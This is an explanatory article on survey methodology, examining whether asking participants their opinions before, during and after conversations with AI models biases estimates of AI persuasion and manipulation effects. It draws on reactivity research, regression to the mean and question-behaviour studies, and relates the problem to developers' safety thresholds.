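# Does repeatedly asking people their beliefs distort measures of AI influence?

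## How studies measure what an AI does to people's beliefs

AI persuasion experiments measure how much a conversation with a large language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, changes what people believe or do. Researchers took the method from survey research and social psychology. They recruit people online, ask them how strongly they agree with a statement, let some of them talk to the model, and compare the ratings. Getting participants to report a belief or attitude, for example on a scale from 0 to 100, is called elicitation. Many of these studies elicit the same opinion twice, and a few elicit it after every message.

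Answering a question about an opinion can change the opinion, or change how a person reports it. Psychologists call this measurement reactivity, a term that covers any change in a person's beliefs, answers or behaviour caused by measuring them. If reactivity in AI experiments is large, the published figures for AI influence could be too low or too high, and the direction of the error is not obvious in advance.

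### One participant's path

Ruth, a hypothetical participant, signs up with a website that pays people to take part in research. The study shows her the statement "The government should raise the tax on air fares" and a slider that runs from 0 for complete disagreement to 100 for complete agreement. She sets it at 40. A computer then randomly assigns her to one of two conversations with an AI model. In the persuasive conversation, the researchers have told the model to persuade her to support the tax. In the neutral one, the same model would discuss whether dogs make better pets than cats. Ruth is assigned the persuasive conversation. She reads four messages from the model and replies to each, objecting in one reply that the tax would hurt families with relatives abroad. She then rates the same statement again and sets the slider at 55.

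Ruth's before-after change, her later rating minus her earlier one, is 15 points. The AI may not have caused all of it, because people in the neutral group, who chatted about pets, also change their ratings. Their views have had ten minutes to settle, and people rarely place a slider in exactly the same spot twice. Suppose both groups start at an average of 48, and the persuasive group finishes at 60 and the neutral group at 52. The average before-after change in the persuasive group is 12 points. The treatment effect, which is the average difference in outcome that the AI conversation causes relative to a control condition, is 60 minus 52, or 8 points.

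Random assignment lets researchers say that a conversation causes a change in belief. Because chance decides who gets which conversation, the two groups start out alike on average, in opinions and everything else. Any gap at the end that is too big for chance must therefore come from what happened in between. The treatment effect in the example is 60 minus 52, which can be calculated without the first set of answers.

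Studies measure a treatment effect against a control group, and they differ in what that group does. It may have a conversation on another topic or no conversation at all. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, the control group reads information cards that lean towards one side. Because the cards may also persuade people, an effect measured against them will tend to be smaller than one measured against a control group given nothing.

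Real studies look much like Ruth's, with more questions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this design with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated three statements about a single political issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Those assigned to a conversation then talked with a model for two to ten turns. Afterwards everyone repeated the ratings and gave reasons for any shift. Participants who talked with a model had therefore already put their position into words, as well as rated the statements, before it made its first argument.

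### What the rating records

A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that a higher tax would reduce flying. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, such as Ruth's lukewarm view of the tax. Agreement with a policy statement usually involves both, and writers on AI persuasion often use "belief" for whatever the slider records.

Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" to mean any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Manipulation is the harmful kind, which bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion is the opposite kind, in which the persuader offers facts and reasons that the other person can examine and reject. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) gives a medical example in which one model supplies facts that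 help someone make a good healthcare decision, while another uses fear to push the person into a harmful one.

A belief rating alone cannot distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion. A fifteen-point change in Ruth's rating looks the same whether accurate or invented emissions figures caused it. Accordingly, although Akbulut and colleagues study manipulation, they call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" and count manipulative tactics separately, in what the model wrote. Any effect that asking has on the ratings is a problem for studies of both manipulation and ordinary persuasion, because both rely on the same kind of rating.

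### Three measurement schedules

A measurement schedule is the plan that fixes when, and how often, researchers ask each participant.

In a post-only design, researchers randomly assign people to groups and ask for their beliefs once, after the treatment. Ruth would not see the slider until her conversation was over. Comparing the groups' ratings is enough to estimate the average treatment effect, but the estimate is noisy. People come to a study with very different opinions about air fares, some near 0 and some near 100, and this spread remains in the final ratings. An effect of a few points is therefore hard to see unless the sample is large.

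In a pre-post design, participants answer the same question before and after the treatment. The design is attractive mainly because it makes estimates more precise. Researchers can remove the part of the final rating that the first rating predicts and compare what remains. In a large randomised study, this adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by roughly 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between first and final ratings. With a correlation of 0.8 that factor is 0.36, so 360 participants give about the same precision as 1,000 would without a first question. Researchers usually pay for each participant, so this saving partly explains why the design is so popular. Hackenburg and colleagues define the persuasive effect as a difference between groups in the final ratings, and adjust for the first ratings to make the estimate more precise.

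First answers also let researchers group people by where they began and estimate the AI's effect on each group. A post-only study might find that the persuasive group finished 8 points higher, but it wouldn't show whether the AI won over opponents of the tax or made supporters more favorable. Even with two answers from everyone, researchers can only estimate average effects. They can't treat Ruth's 15-point change as the AI's effect on her, because nobody knows where she would have put the slider after ten minutes discussing dogs and cats.

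Asking about people's attitudes at the start also helps researchers handle dropout. If people leave one group more often than the other before the end, the groups stop being comparable. Hackenburg and colleagues checked their results by substituting the earlier attitude wherever the final one was missing, which a post-only study can't do because it has no earlier answer.

In turn-by-turn elicitation, participants also answer after each message from the AI. Ruth's record might then read 40 at the start, 52, 58, 57 and 55 after the model's four messages, and 55 at the close. Her answers during the conversation are intermediate judgments, meaning judgments that researchers request while evidence or arguments are still arriving. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built the experimental platform in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* around this schedule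 because it shows when beliefs moved. Ruth's answer rose 12 points after the first message and fell 3 points over the last two. A pre-post study would record the same result for her as for someone who climbed steadily from 40 to 55. Researchers need repeated measurements of this kind to learn which arguments persuade, or whether a model's influence builds up over a long exchange.

Researchers can add a follow-up to any of these schedules. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants in one of their studies again a month later to see how much of the effect had lasted. By then, participants had already answered the same questions twice, so the follow-up measured how well an opinion lasts after someone has stated it, explained it and stated it again.

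### The person nobody questions

Outside experiments, chatbot users aren't asked to rate their beliefs on a slider. Someone who asks a model about the air fare tax reads the replies, perhaps shifts their view a little, and closes the window. To learn how AI affects public opinion, researchers need to know its influence on people like this, but they can observe it only in people they question.

The post-only design comes closest to measuring the AI's influence without changing it. Participants answer its one question after the conversation, too late to affect how they took in the arguments. Only their report of the influence can still be distorted, since a person with no settled view may make one up when the slider appears, or may give the answer that seems wanted. Under every other schedule, participants answer at least one question before the influence is complete. In a pre-post study, Ruth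 puts herself on record at 40 just before she sees the model's arguments, and in a turn-by-turn study she goes on record again after each one.

The first question can change what Ruth comes to believe or only what she reports. Having said 40, she might listen more sceptically and end up less convinced than she otherwise would have. Or she might be fully convinced but stay near 40 because a big jump would make her look easily led. Either would cause attenuation, meaning that the measured effect is smaller than the true one. The first question can also make the measured effect too large, if it leads Ruth to pay closer attention to good arguments than she would at home, or if she guesses that the researchers want her answer to change and changes it to please them.

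### Why the size of the error matters

An error of half a point would interest mainly methodologists, but a large one would matter to others too, because AI developers now use these measurements when deciding what to release.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the company's rules for handling severe risks from its most advanced models. It is built around "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. In September 2025 the company announced a level for harmful manipulation, which it still labels exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings over the course of interactions, to a degree that would reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company can release such a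 model to outside users only after an internal governance body has reviewed a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is under control) and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The framework also recommends tighter security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) relies primarily on a human experiment, with opinion ratings before and after the interaction, to assess whether the model had reached the manipulation threshold. The company concluded that it had not and judged the model acceptable to deploy. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) again assesses the model against the manipulation threshold.

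The definition of the level gives no number of points, so it is hard to say how much error would be acceptable in such a decision. In a hypothetical case, a developer investigates further whenever a model shifts opinion by more than 10 points, and a new model's true effect is 12. If asking people their opinions beforehand reduces the measured effect by a third, the result will be 8 and the developer will not investigate. If asking instead inflates the effect by a third, a model with a true effect of 8 will measure about 10.7 and be held up for investigation.

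Google DeepMind has published more about its procedure than most, but other developers are interested too. Akbulut and colleagues point to public documents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI that mention harmful manipulation or related ideas. These include model cards, which developers publish with a new model to describe how they tested it and what they found.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices when they cause significant harm or are likely to. Recital 29 describes techniques that impair a person's autonomy, decision-making or free choice, including some that people notice and still cannot resist. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to meet their obligations under the Act, is more directly relevant to testing. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code's safety and security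 chapter requires providers always to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons threats (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyber offence and loss of control. Providers have to gauge how likely and how severe each risk is and decide whether the level is acceptable. An experiment on human participants would give them the most direct evidence about manipulation, and its designers would have to decide when and how often to ask participants about their beliefs.

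### Four routes from asking to a different answer

Psychologists studied the effects of asking people questions for decades before researchers began testing chatbots, and their work suggests four main ways that asking could change the effect a study measures.

The first is accessibility, or how easily an attitude comes to mind, which researchers usually measure by response time. An attitude that Ruth has just reported may come to mind sooner when the model starts arguing, and may affect how she reads the argument.

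Extremity is how far an answer is from the midpoint of the scale. Repeatedly stating the same view may make it more extreme, so a mild supporter of the tax could become a strong one without hearing any new argument.

Resistance is how little a person's attitude changes in response to arguments against it, and it may increase once the person has committed to a numerical rating.

Last, the questions may reveal the study's purpose and so cause a demand effect, in which participants change their answers because of what they think the researcher expects.

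## When asking biases the estimate and when the error cancels out

Asking can change people's answers without biasing the treatment effect. Suppose an opening question about the air fare tax raises Ruth's final rating by 3 points. If it raises the ratings of people who chat about pets by the same amount, both groups finish higher and the gap between them stays the same. French, Miles and colleagues (2021) make this point about health trials in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, explaining that reactivity alone does not bias a trial's result. Bias arises when asking affects one group more than the other.

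### Two treatments and two schedules

A little notation makes this exact. Write a participant's final rating as *Y*(*d*, *m*), where *d* is the treatment and *m* is the measurement schedule. For Ruth, *d* = 1 means the persuasive conversation and *d* = 0 the neutral one. If researchers ask her only at the end, *m* = 0, and if they also ask at the start, *m* = 1. She has four possible final ratings, and a study can observe only one of them. Random assignment lets researchers estimate the averages instead:

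effect under schedule *m* = average *Y*(1, *m*) − average *Y*(0, *m*)

A post-only study estimates this effect with *m* = 0, and a pre-post study with *m* = 1. Now let *R*(1) be the amount by which the opening question changes the average final rating in the persuasive group, which is average *Y*(1, 1) − average *Y*(1, 0). Let *R*(0) be the same quantity for the neutral group. Subtracting one effect from the other gives

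pre-post effect − post-only effect = *R*(1) − *R*(0)

In the earlier example, the persuasive group finished at 60 and the neutral group at 52, a treatment effect of 8. If the opening question had raised both groups by 3 points, they would have finished at 57 and 49 without it, and the effect would still be 8. But if the question had raised only the neutral group by 3 points, the groups would have finished at 60 and 49 without it. The true effect would then be 11, and the pre-post study would have underestimated it by 3 points. When asking affects the two groups differently, statisticians call it an interaction between asking and treatment.

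A study that asks everyone the opening question can't distinguish these cases, because it records 60 and 52 in both. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, analyse a similar problem, in which researchers ask about a participant's characteristics before the treatment. They show that if everyone is asked, no amount of data will reveal the average effect on people who weren't asked, unless the researchers add an assumption. It is enough to assume that the question influences nobody, that its influence doesn't depend on the treatment, or that reactions in opposite directions cancel. Evidence of little reactivity in other experiments would make the assumption easier to believe, but Blackwell and colleagues still consider it a strong one.

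### How the two groups come to react differently

The most obvious source of bias is asking one group more often than another. In a turn-by-turn study, a control group that has no conversation might answer two questions while the persuasive group answers six. Reactivity that would have cancelled out under equal schedules then stays in the estimate. French and colleagues recommend measuring every group in a trial identically and as little as possible.

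Measuring the treatment and control groups on identical schedules can still leave bias, because a question can have some of the same effect as the treatment. French and colleagues give the example of a programme that uses pedometers to encourage walking. If the researchers also measure everyone's walking with pedometers, the control group receives part of the programme, and the programme looks less effective than it is. Blackwell and colleagues raise a similar concern about an experiment in Kenya by Horowitz and Klaus, who compared a generic campaign speech with one about land rights. People who have just been asked how secure their own land is may already be thinking about the issue, so the land rights speech may have less effect on them.

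The error can also go the other way. Miles, Elbourne and colleagues (2018) point out in *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)* that a question may start people thinking and so make them more receptive to what follows.

The slider's limits can also produce an interaction. If asking pushes everyone's answers upwards and the persuasive group is already close to 100, that group has less room to rise, so the gap between the groups narrows.

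The most plausible interaction in a persuasion study is probably between the AI's influence and people's wish to be consistent. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, call this the "opinion anchor" hypothesis, in which people want their later answers to match their earlier ones and measured effects shrink as a result. This wish has little effect in the neutral control group, where few people have changed their minds. It mainly holds back the answers of people the AI has persuaded, so subtracting the control group does almost nothing to correct it.

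### What a before-after change contains

With no control group to subtract, even harmless reactivity counts as persuasion. The average before-after change in the persuasive group has three parts:

before-after change = post-only effect + *R*(1) + change that would have happened anyway

The last part, the background change, is the difference between the average first answer and the average *Y*(0, 0), the final rating of people who neither encountered the arguments nor answered an opening question. The neutral group's before-after change is *R*(0) plus the same background change. Subtracting it from the before-after change of the group that encountered the arguments removes the background change and leaves the post-only effect plus *R*(1) − *R*(0).

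In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they believed, and an AI model argued against it. Their average confidence in the theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9, a before-after change of 14.6 points. Other participants, assigned at random, talked with the model about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs, and their confidence fell by 1.4 points. The treatment effect is therefore about 13 points, and the before-after change overstated it only slightly.

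However, that control group can't be used to detect an interaction, because everyone in both groups had described the theory, given reasons for believing it and rated it before the conversation started. In a separate experiment, Costello and colleagues asked some participants to rate the theory before giving their reasons. Their belief fell by 10.3 points, compared with 10.9 in the usual order. This is mildly reassuring about question order, but the comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, and no one in it skipped the first rating.

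Some studies have no control group that answers twice without encountering an argument. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, had 200 people in Israel answer five yes-or-no policy questions, discuss them with a person or a chatbot or read a paragraph written by one, and answer again. After conversations with the chatbot, 19.2% of answers had changed. Everyone encountered an argument between the two rounds, so the number who would have switched anyway is unknown. Havin and Kleinman treat the change as significant because its confidence interval excludes zero, but it could exclude zero without any persuasion, since people sometimes answer the same question differently and a share of changed answers can't be negative. Better evidence is that people in conversations switched more often when their partner had disagreed with them at the start. The comparison of chatbots with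 humans is also sounder than the 19.2% figure, since every group answered the same questions at the same points.

### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean accounts for part of the background change. Any single rating mixes a person's usual view with passing influences such as mood, a recent headline or a careless hand on the slider. People who give a very high rating include many for whom those influences happened to push it up. When the group answers again, its average tends to be closer to that of the whole sample. Unlike reactivity, this would happen even if the first question had no influence on anyone, as long as ratings are noisy and researchers select people by their first rating.

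Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, gives a formula for its size. For people whose first score is beyond some cutoff, the expected movement back towards the average is

*C* × *σ* × (1 − *ρ*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the first scores, *ρ* is the correlation between first and second scores, and *C* depends on how extreme the cutoff is. Take a slider on which ratings average 50 with a standard deviation of 25, and pick everyone above 50. *C* is then about 0.8. With a correlation of 0.8, this group will drop by about 4 points with no persuasion at all.

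In an ordinary study these movements largely cancel, because high raters come down while low raters go up. They stop cancelling when the AI argues against each person's first answer. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, the model argued for the statement if a participant's first rating was 50 or below and against it otherwise, and movement in the model's direction counted as positive. Low raters who drift up and high raters who drift down then both look persuaded, and the 4 points in the example become 4 points of apparent AI influence on the average participant.

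Moore and colleagues included a comparison group that talked about something unrelated, and all three groups that encountered the arguments shifted significantly more than it did. But the comparison group had only nine participants, so it gives at best a rough idea of how much to subtract from the other groups' shifts. They also recruited some groups at different times and filled them by quota, so participants were not randomly assigned.

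The expected regression depends on how stable the ratings are. In the control group of *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment on spoken conversations with AI, opinions before and after correlated at 0.94. With that correlation, the 4 points would shrink to 1.2. The correlation may be this high partly because people remembered their first answer and repeated it.

The time between ratings matters as well. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) checks for regression to the mean by splitting the control group into people who began above and below 5 on the rating scale. Neither group's ratings changed significantly over five minutes, but the ratings of those who began high had fallen when the researchers asked again more than two weeks later. The comparisons included only about fifty people who began high and, at the follow-up, about twenty who began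 low, so a small early drift could have gone unnoticed.

The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but slider ratings often pile up at the ends. Linden shows how far off the formula can be, using 34 people with poor physical health scores in the control group of a health coaching study. Without any coaching, their average rose by 8.3 points in three months, while the formula predicted a rise of 3.4. A randomly assigned control group is a safer remedy because both groups should regress equally, whatever the distribution.

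Even then, a finding that the AI moved people with extreme views the most needs a comparison with control participants who started at the same score. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, show that the change in a score is always correlated with the starting score, usually negatively.

### Altered reports and altered beliefs

An opening question can change what Ruth believes or only what she reports, and either change can produce an interaction. Miles and colleagues similarly distinguish between changes in behaviour and changes in how people report it in health trials. This distinction is important when researchers decide how many questions to ask.

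The following numbers are invented. Ruth begins at 40, and each of the model's four messages would move her belief by 5 points if nobody asked her anything, taking her to 45, 50, 55 and then 60. A post-only study asks her once, at the end, and records 60, which is 20 points above where she began. For simplicity, suppose people in the neutral group stay at 40 under every schedule, so Ruth's change is also the treatment effect.

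Suppose first that asking changes a participant's answers but not her beliefs. She wants to seem consistent, so each answer is 80% her current belief and 20% her previous answer. In a pre-post study, her previous answer is 40 and her belief at the end is 60. Her final answer is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56, so the study records a change of +16.

In a turn-by-turn study she also answers after each message, and the answer after the fourth is the final one:

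- After message 1: 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 40 = 44
- After message 2: 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 44 = 48.8
- After message 3: 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 48.8 = 53.76
- After message 4: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 53.76 = 58.75

The study records about +18.8, which is closer to the truth than the pre-post study's estimate. Her last answer is still biased towards an earlier one, but she gave that answer just one message earlier, when most of the persuasion had already happened.

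Now suppose that asking alters her belief and that she reports it accurately. Each time she states a position she becomes harder to move, and every question she has already answered cuts the force of later messages by a further 20%. In a pre-post study one question comes before all four messages. Each message moves her 4 points instead of 5, and the study again records +16. In a turn-by-turn study the questions accumulate:

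- Message 1, after one question: 5 × 0.8 = 4
- Message 2, after two: 5 × 0.8² = 3.2
- Message 3, after three: 5 × 0.8³ = 2.56
- Message 4, after four: 5 × 0.8⁴ = 2.05

These add up to 11.8, so the study misses about two fifths of the influence the AI would have had on someone nobody questioned.

| Schedule | Asking alters the report | Asking alters the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Post-only | +20 | +20 |
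| Pre-post | +16 | +16 |
| Turn-by-turn | +18.8 | +11.8 |

Asking more often can therefore reduce the bias or increase it. If the bias is in what people report, frequent questions reduce it, because each answer is influenced by a more recent one. If the bias is in what people believe, each extra question increases it. The pre-post figure is 16 in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them. Researchers would have to compare turn-by-turn results with those of a study that asks less often.

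The two cases also call for different remedies. When only the report is wrong, Ruth believes 60, and a better final measure could in principle reveal it, such as a choice she makes without thinking of her earlier answers. When the belief itself has changed, her final answer of 51.8 is accurate, and no improvement to the last question will recover the 60 because she never believed it.

Real people may not follow either rule, and both effects could operate at once. Asking could also bias the estimate upwards. If each question made Ruth more attentive and strengthened the effect of later messages by 20%, the pre-post study would record +24 and the turn-by-turn study about +32.

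### Comparing one AI model with another

Developers often want to know which of several models is most persuasive, and some bias doesn't change the answer. If repeated asking shrinks every model's effect by the same proportion, their ranking stays the same. For example, a 20% reduction would turn true effects of 12, 10 and 5 points into measured effects of 9.6, 8 and 4, and the first model would still have 1.2 times the effect of the second. The gaps between models would be smaller, however, so a study would need more participants to detect them. The bias also still matters when a developer compares a single model with a fixed threshold.

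Repeated questions are sure to preserve the ranking of models only if they shrink every model's measured effect by the same proportion, and the way a model argues could make the shrinkage uneven. One model might make its whole case in the first message, moving people 18 points, and add nothing afterwards. The model in Ruth's example is more persuasive, moving people 5 points with each of four messages and 20 points in all. But if each question makes people harder to move, a turn-by-turn study will record 14.4 points for the model that argues early and 11.8 for the gradual one, because the early arguments arrive after one question and most of the gradual model's arguments arrive after several. A pre-post study would rank them correctly, recording 14.4 points for the early model and 16 for the gradual one.

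In practice, asking people twice may change which of two effects looks larger. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six political survey experiments with and without an earlier question. The repetition shrank effects by 20% on average, but the amount varied a good deal. In one of their samples, when people answered once, telling them where the parties stood on importing prescription drugs widened the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 12.5% of the scale, and telling them how little the government spends on foreign aid raised support for it by 8.9%. When people answered twice, the figures were 5.5% and 6.5%, so the order reversed. The estimates are too uncertain to rule out chance as the cause of the reversal. Still, one effect shrank by 56% and the other by 26%, so multiplying every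 pre-post result by the same correction factor would not have restored the original order.

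## Answering makes an attitude come to mind faster and can change what people do next

Someone who has just reported an opinion can usually report it again a little faster. A study of AI persuasion records where Ruth sets the slider, not how long she takes, so faster answers wouldn't matter by themselves. They would matter if an opinion that comes to mind quickly also has more influence on how she reads the model's arguments, or on whether she signs a petition about air fares.

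### An attitude as a link in memory

The usual explanation for the faster answers is a model of memory. *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength* (Fazio, 2007) describes an attitude as a link between an object, such as a person, brand or policy, and an evaluation of it. For Ruth, the object is the air fare tax and the evaluation is something like "mildly bad". If the link is strong, coming across the object brings the evaluation to mind automatically, but if it is weak, Ruth has to stop and work out what she thinks.

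Each time people express an attitude, they strengthen the link between the object and their evaluation of it. A stronger link produces a faster answer, so psychologists use response time to measure an attitude's accessibility, or how easily it comes to mind. The evaluation itself need not change. After rating the tax at 40 five times, Ruth could still rate it at 40 but answer faster.

Powell and Fazio (1984), in *Attitude Accessibility as a Function of Repeated Attitudinal Expression*, varied how often people gave their view of an issue on a survey: never, once, three times or six times. They then timed the answers to a further question about each issue. Every participant answered about some issues often and others not at all, so a person who was generally quick or slow couldn't distort the comparison. People answered faster the more often they had already given their view, and most of the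 gain came from answering once instead of never.

Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, repeated the experiment with 150 students at the University of Colorado and 15 issues, including acid rain, capital punishment and offshore oil drilling. On paper questionnaires, each student gave their view on some issues once, on others two, four or six times, and on others not at all. Each issue then appeared on a computer screen, followed by "Good?" or "Bad?", and the students pressed yes or no as fast as they could. They were again faster on issues they had answered about more often. This time, each additional answer seemed to add a similar gain in speed, with no reliable sign that the first answer added more than later ones.

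The response times are too uneven to establish how speed changes with the number of earlier answers. In the first round on the computer, averaged over the two versions of the questionnaire, students took about 1.23 seconds on issues they had never rated, 1.15 after one answer, 1.19 after two, 1.16 after four and 1.10 after six. In the second round the advantage of earlier answers disappeared, as it had for Powell and Fazio. By then the students had judged every issue on the computer once, including those missing from their questionnaires. Perhaps that one recent answer was enough to make them as fast on the missing issues as on the others, which would support Powell and Fazio's view that the first answer produces most of the speed-up.

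How the gain builds up over repeated answers matters when researchers choose how often to measure an attitude. If the first answer produces most of the gain, a pre-post study already makes an attitude nearly as accessible as a turn-by-turn study does. If the gain is linear, every extra rating adds about as much as the first. The answer format seems to matter less. In Downing and colleagues' study, half the students first answered on nine-point scales and half chose between two words, and the gain from repetition did not differ reliably between the two groups.

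A tenth of a second is a small change, but it could matter because of what else goes with a fast answer. In research that Downing and colleagues review, people act more consistently with attitudes that come to mind easily. *Generalization of Attitude Accessibility* summarises work in which such attitudes also resist change more. But people whose attitudes come to mind quickly may differ in other ways. Direct experience also makes attitudes come to mind faster, so a frequent flyer probably answers quickly about air fares and has good reasons for not changing the answer. One extra rating might make Ruth answer faster without making her attitude harder to change. Powell and Fazio found only a weak correlation between speed and extremity, although Downing and colleagues found that repeated answers can make attitudes more extreme.

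### Opinions that begin with the question

Fazio's model describes how answering a question strengthens an existing link. Feldman and Lynch (1988), in *Self-Generated Validity and Other Effects of Measurement*, argue that a question can also create an attitude, belief or intention that the person did not have.

They argue that people who have never thought about an issue seldom refuse to answer questions about it. Instead, these people put an opinion together from whatever comes to mind, such as a half-remembered headline or a general dislike of taxes. Once they have reported that opinion, it is in their memory. When a related question or decision comes up, they base their response on the earlier answer if it comes to mind and seems more informative than anything else that does. Their answers then agree with one another, and with what they do, partly because they drew on the first answer.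 This is the "self-generated validity" in the paper's title. The act of rating may therefore have produced some of the agreement between ratings and behaviour that a researcher would normally take as evidence that the ratings were good measures of an existing attitude.

Some psychologists go further and think people build a new evaluation each time from whatever is in mind. If they are right, there may be no stored attitude for the first question to change, but people still have their first answer in mind when they are asked the second question.

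For AI persuasion studies, this argument matters most on obscure topics. Nearly everyone has a view on capital punishment, but far fewer have one on how often the government should renew fish farm licences. Suppose a pre-post study asks Ruth about fish farms before showing her the model's arguments, and she picks 45 because she has to pick something. She then reads the arguments having just declared herself slightly opposed. In a post-only study, she would have read them with no opinion, like many people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar policy.

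The distortion isn't necessarily largest on obscure topics. According to Feldman and Lynch, people rely on an earlier answer only if nothing more informative comes to mind. Ruth knows that her 45 was close to a guess, so if the model gives her five relevant facts about fish farms, she has good reason to drop it. She is more likely to stick with 45 if the model's argument is weak, or if she is in the control group, hears nothing about fish farms and has only her earlier answer to go on. But repeating earlier answers may barely distort the control group's average, because those participants have no new reason to change their minds.

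### From an answer to a purchase

Market researchers ask people what they plan to buy and use the answers to forecast sales, so it matters to them whether asking changes what people do. *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?* (Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein, 1993) found, in a national sample of more than 40,000 people, that asking people once whether they intended to buy a car raised the rate at which they bought one over the next six months by more than 35%. This is a relative increase, so if 20 in every 1,000 people would have bought a car without being asked, about 27 would after being asked.

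The question also influenced which car people chose. Fitzsimons and Morwitz (1996), in *The Effect of Measuring Intent on Brand-Level Purchase Behavior*, found that car owners became more likely to buy the same brand again after someone asked about their intentions. We would expect this if the question made existing attitudes more accessible. A question about buying a car reminds owners of their current car and their opinion of it, which is usually favorable, since they have kept the car.

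Asking people about a behaviour can change whether they later do it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. Researchers measure it by comparing people who answered the question with people who didn't. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) pooled 116 such tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.30), which is small by convention.

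The true average is probably smaller. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and a small study usually finds one only when its estimate is large. If this happens often, small published studies will show larger effects than big ones, as Wood and colleagues found. They used a method that estimates how many studies are missing and fills them in, which added 18 studies and lowered the average to 0.15.

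The estimated effect is even smaller in trials that measured health behaviours. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 trials with about 104,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.06, with signs of publication bias. The average was −0.02 in the six trials with plans registered in advance, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04, and 0.09 in the other 37. The registered trials differed considerably in their questions and the behaviours they measured, so they don't prove that the effect is absent, but they included more than half of the participants.

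Standardised effects are hard to picture, so the last column of the table converts them into petition-signing rates, assuming 30% of people would sign without first being asked any questions. The conversion uses the usual formula for turning standardised effects into odds ratios.

| Pooled estimate | Standardised effect | Share who would sign after a question |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, all tests | 0.24 | 40% |
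| Wood and colleagues, adjusted for missing studies | 0.15 | 36% |
| Miles and colleagues, all 43 health trials | 0.06 | 32% |
| Miles and colleagues, six registered trials | −0.02 | 29% |

The effects varied widely between studies. In Wood and colleagues' analysis, laboratory studies had an average effect of 0.38 and field studies 0.17. Students reacted more than other people. Effects were larger for behaviours that other people approve of, and the average was slightly below zero for risky or undesirable behaviours. Asking people to predict what they would do had an effect of 0.29, while asking what they intended to do had an effect of 0.12, which could be due to chance.

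Most of this literature tests questions that ask for a prediction or an intention, which AI persuasion studies rarely ask. Some of the health trials are a closer comparison because they included questions about attitudes. The average effect was 0.07 in those trials and 0.05 in trials without such questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Accessibility does not explain these effects very well either. On this account, a question makes an attitude easier to retrieve and the person then acts on it. Too few studies timed participants' answers for Wood and colleagues to test this directly, so they built an index by multiplying a rating of how favourable people's attitudes were likely to be by the proportion who had returned the questionnaire. The index was related to effect size in the expected direction but accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation between studies. Some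 effects also lasted up to a year, by which time any gain in retrieval speed had presumably faded.

Wood and colleagues found no better support for two rival explanations. They found no evidence that a question reminds people of a gap between what they do and what they think they should do, which they then act to close. Another explanation is that imagining doing something makes it easier to do later, but the result was the opposite of what this predicts. Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, in *A meta-analytic synthesis of the question-behavior effect*, also point to the large number of competing explanations and to how much the questions and behaviours vary. Without a settled mechanism, it is difficult to say in advance which AI studies need to account for the effect.

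### Surveys that changed what households did

In all of this research, people answered a question about the behaviour that researchers later measured. In *Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates*, Zwane, Zinman and colleagues (2011) tested whether an ordinary household survey could have a similar effect. They ran five field experiments, three about health and two about small loans. In each, they randomly chose whom to survey and later checked who used a related product, without relying on people's own reports. The surveys made people more likely to treat their drinking water and to take out medical insurance, but had no detectable effect on borrowing.

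In one experiment in the Philippines, surveyed households were 25% more likely to take up insurance, even when the offer came several months after the interview. According to the World Bank's *Sometimes a survey interview bequeaths more than the token gift of appreciation*, the survey contained hundreds of questions, with no more than six about insurance and none about what people intended to do. The households could hardly have guessed what the researchers were interested in, and the researchers took the outcome from administrative records. Zwane and colleagues suggest that the survey affected attention. People have many things to think about, and a survey may remind them of a need they had neglected, whereas they may already have been paying attention to borrowing.

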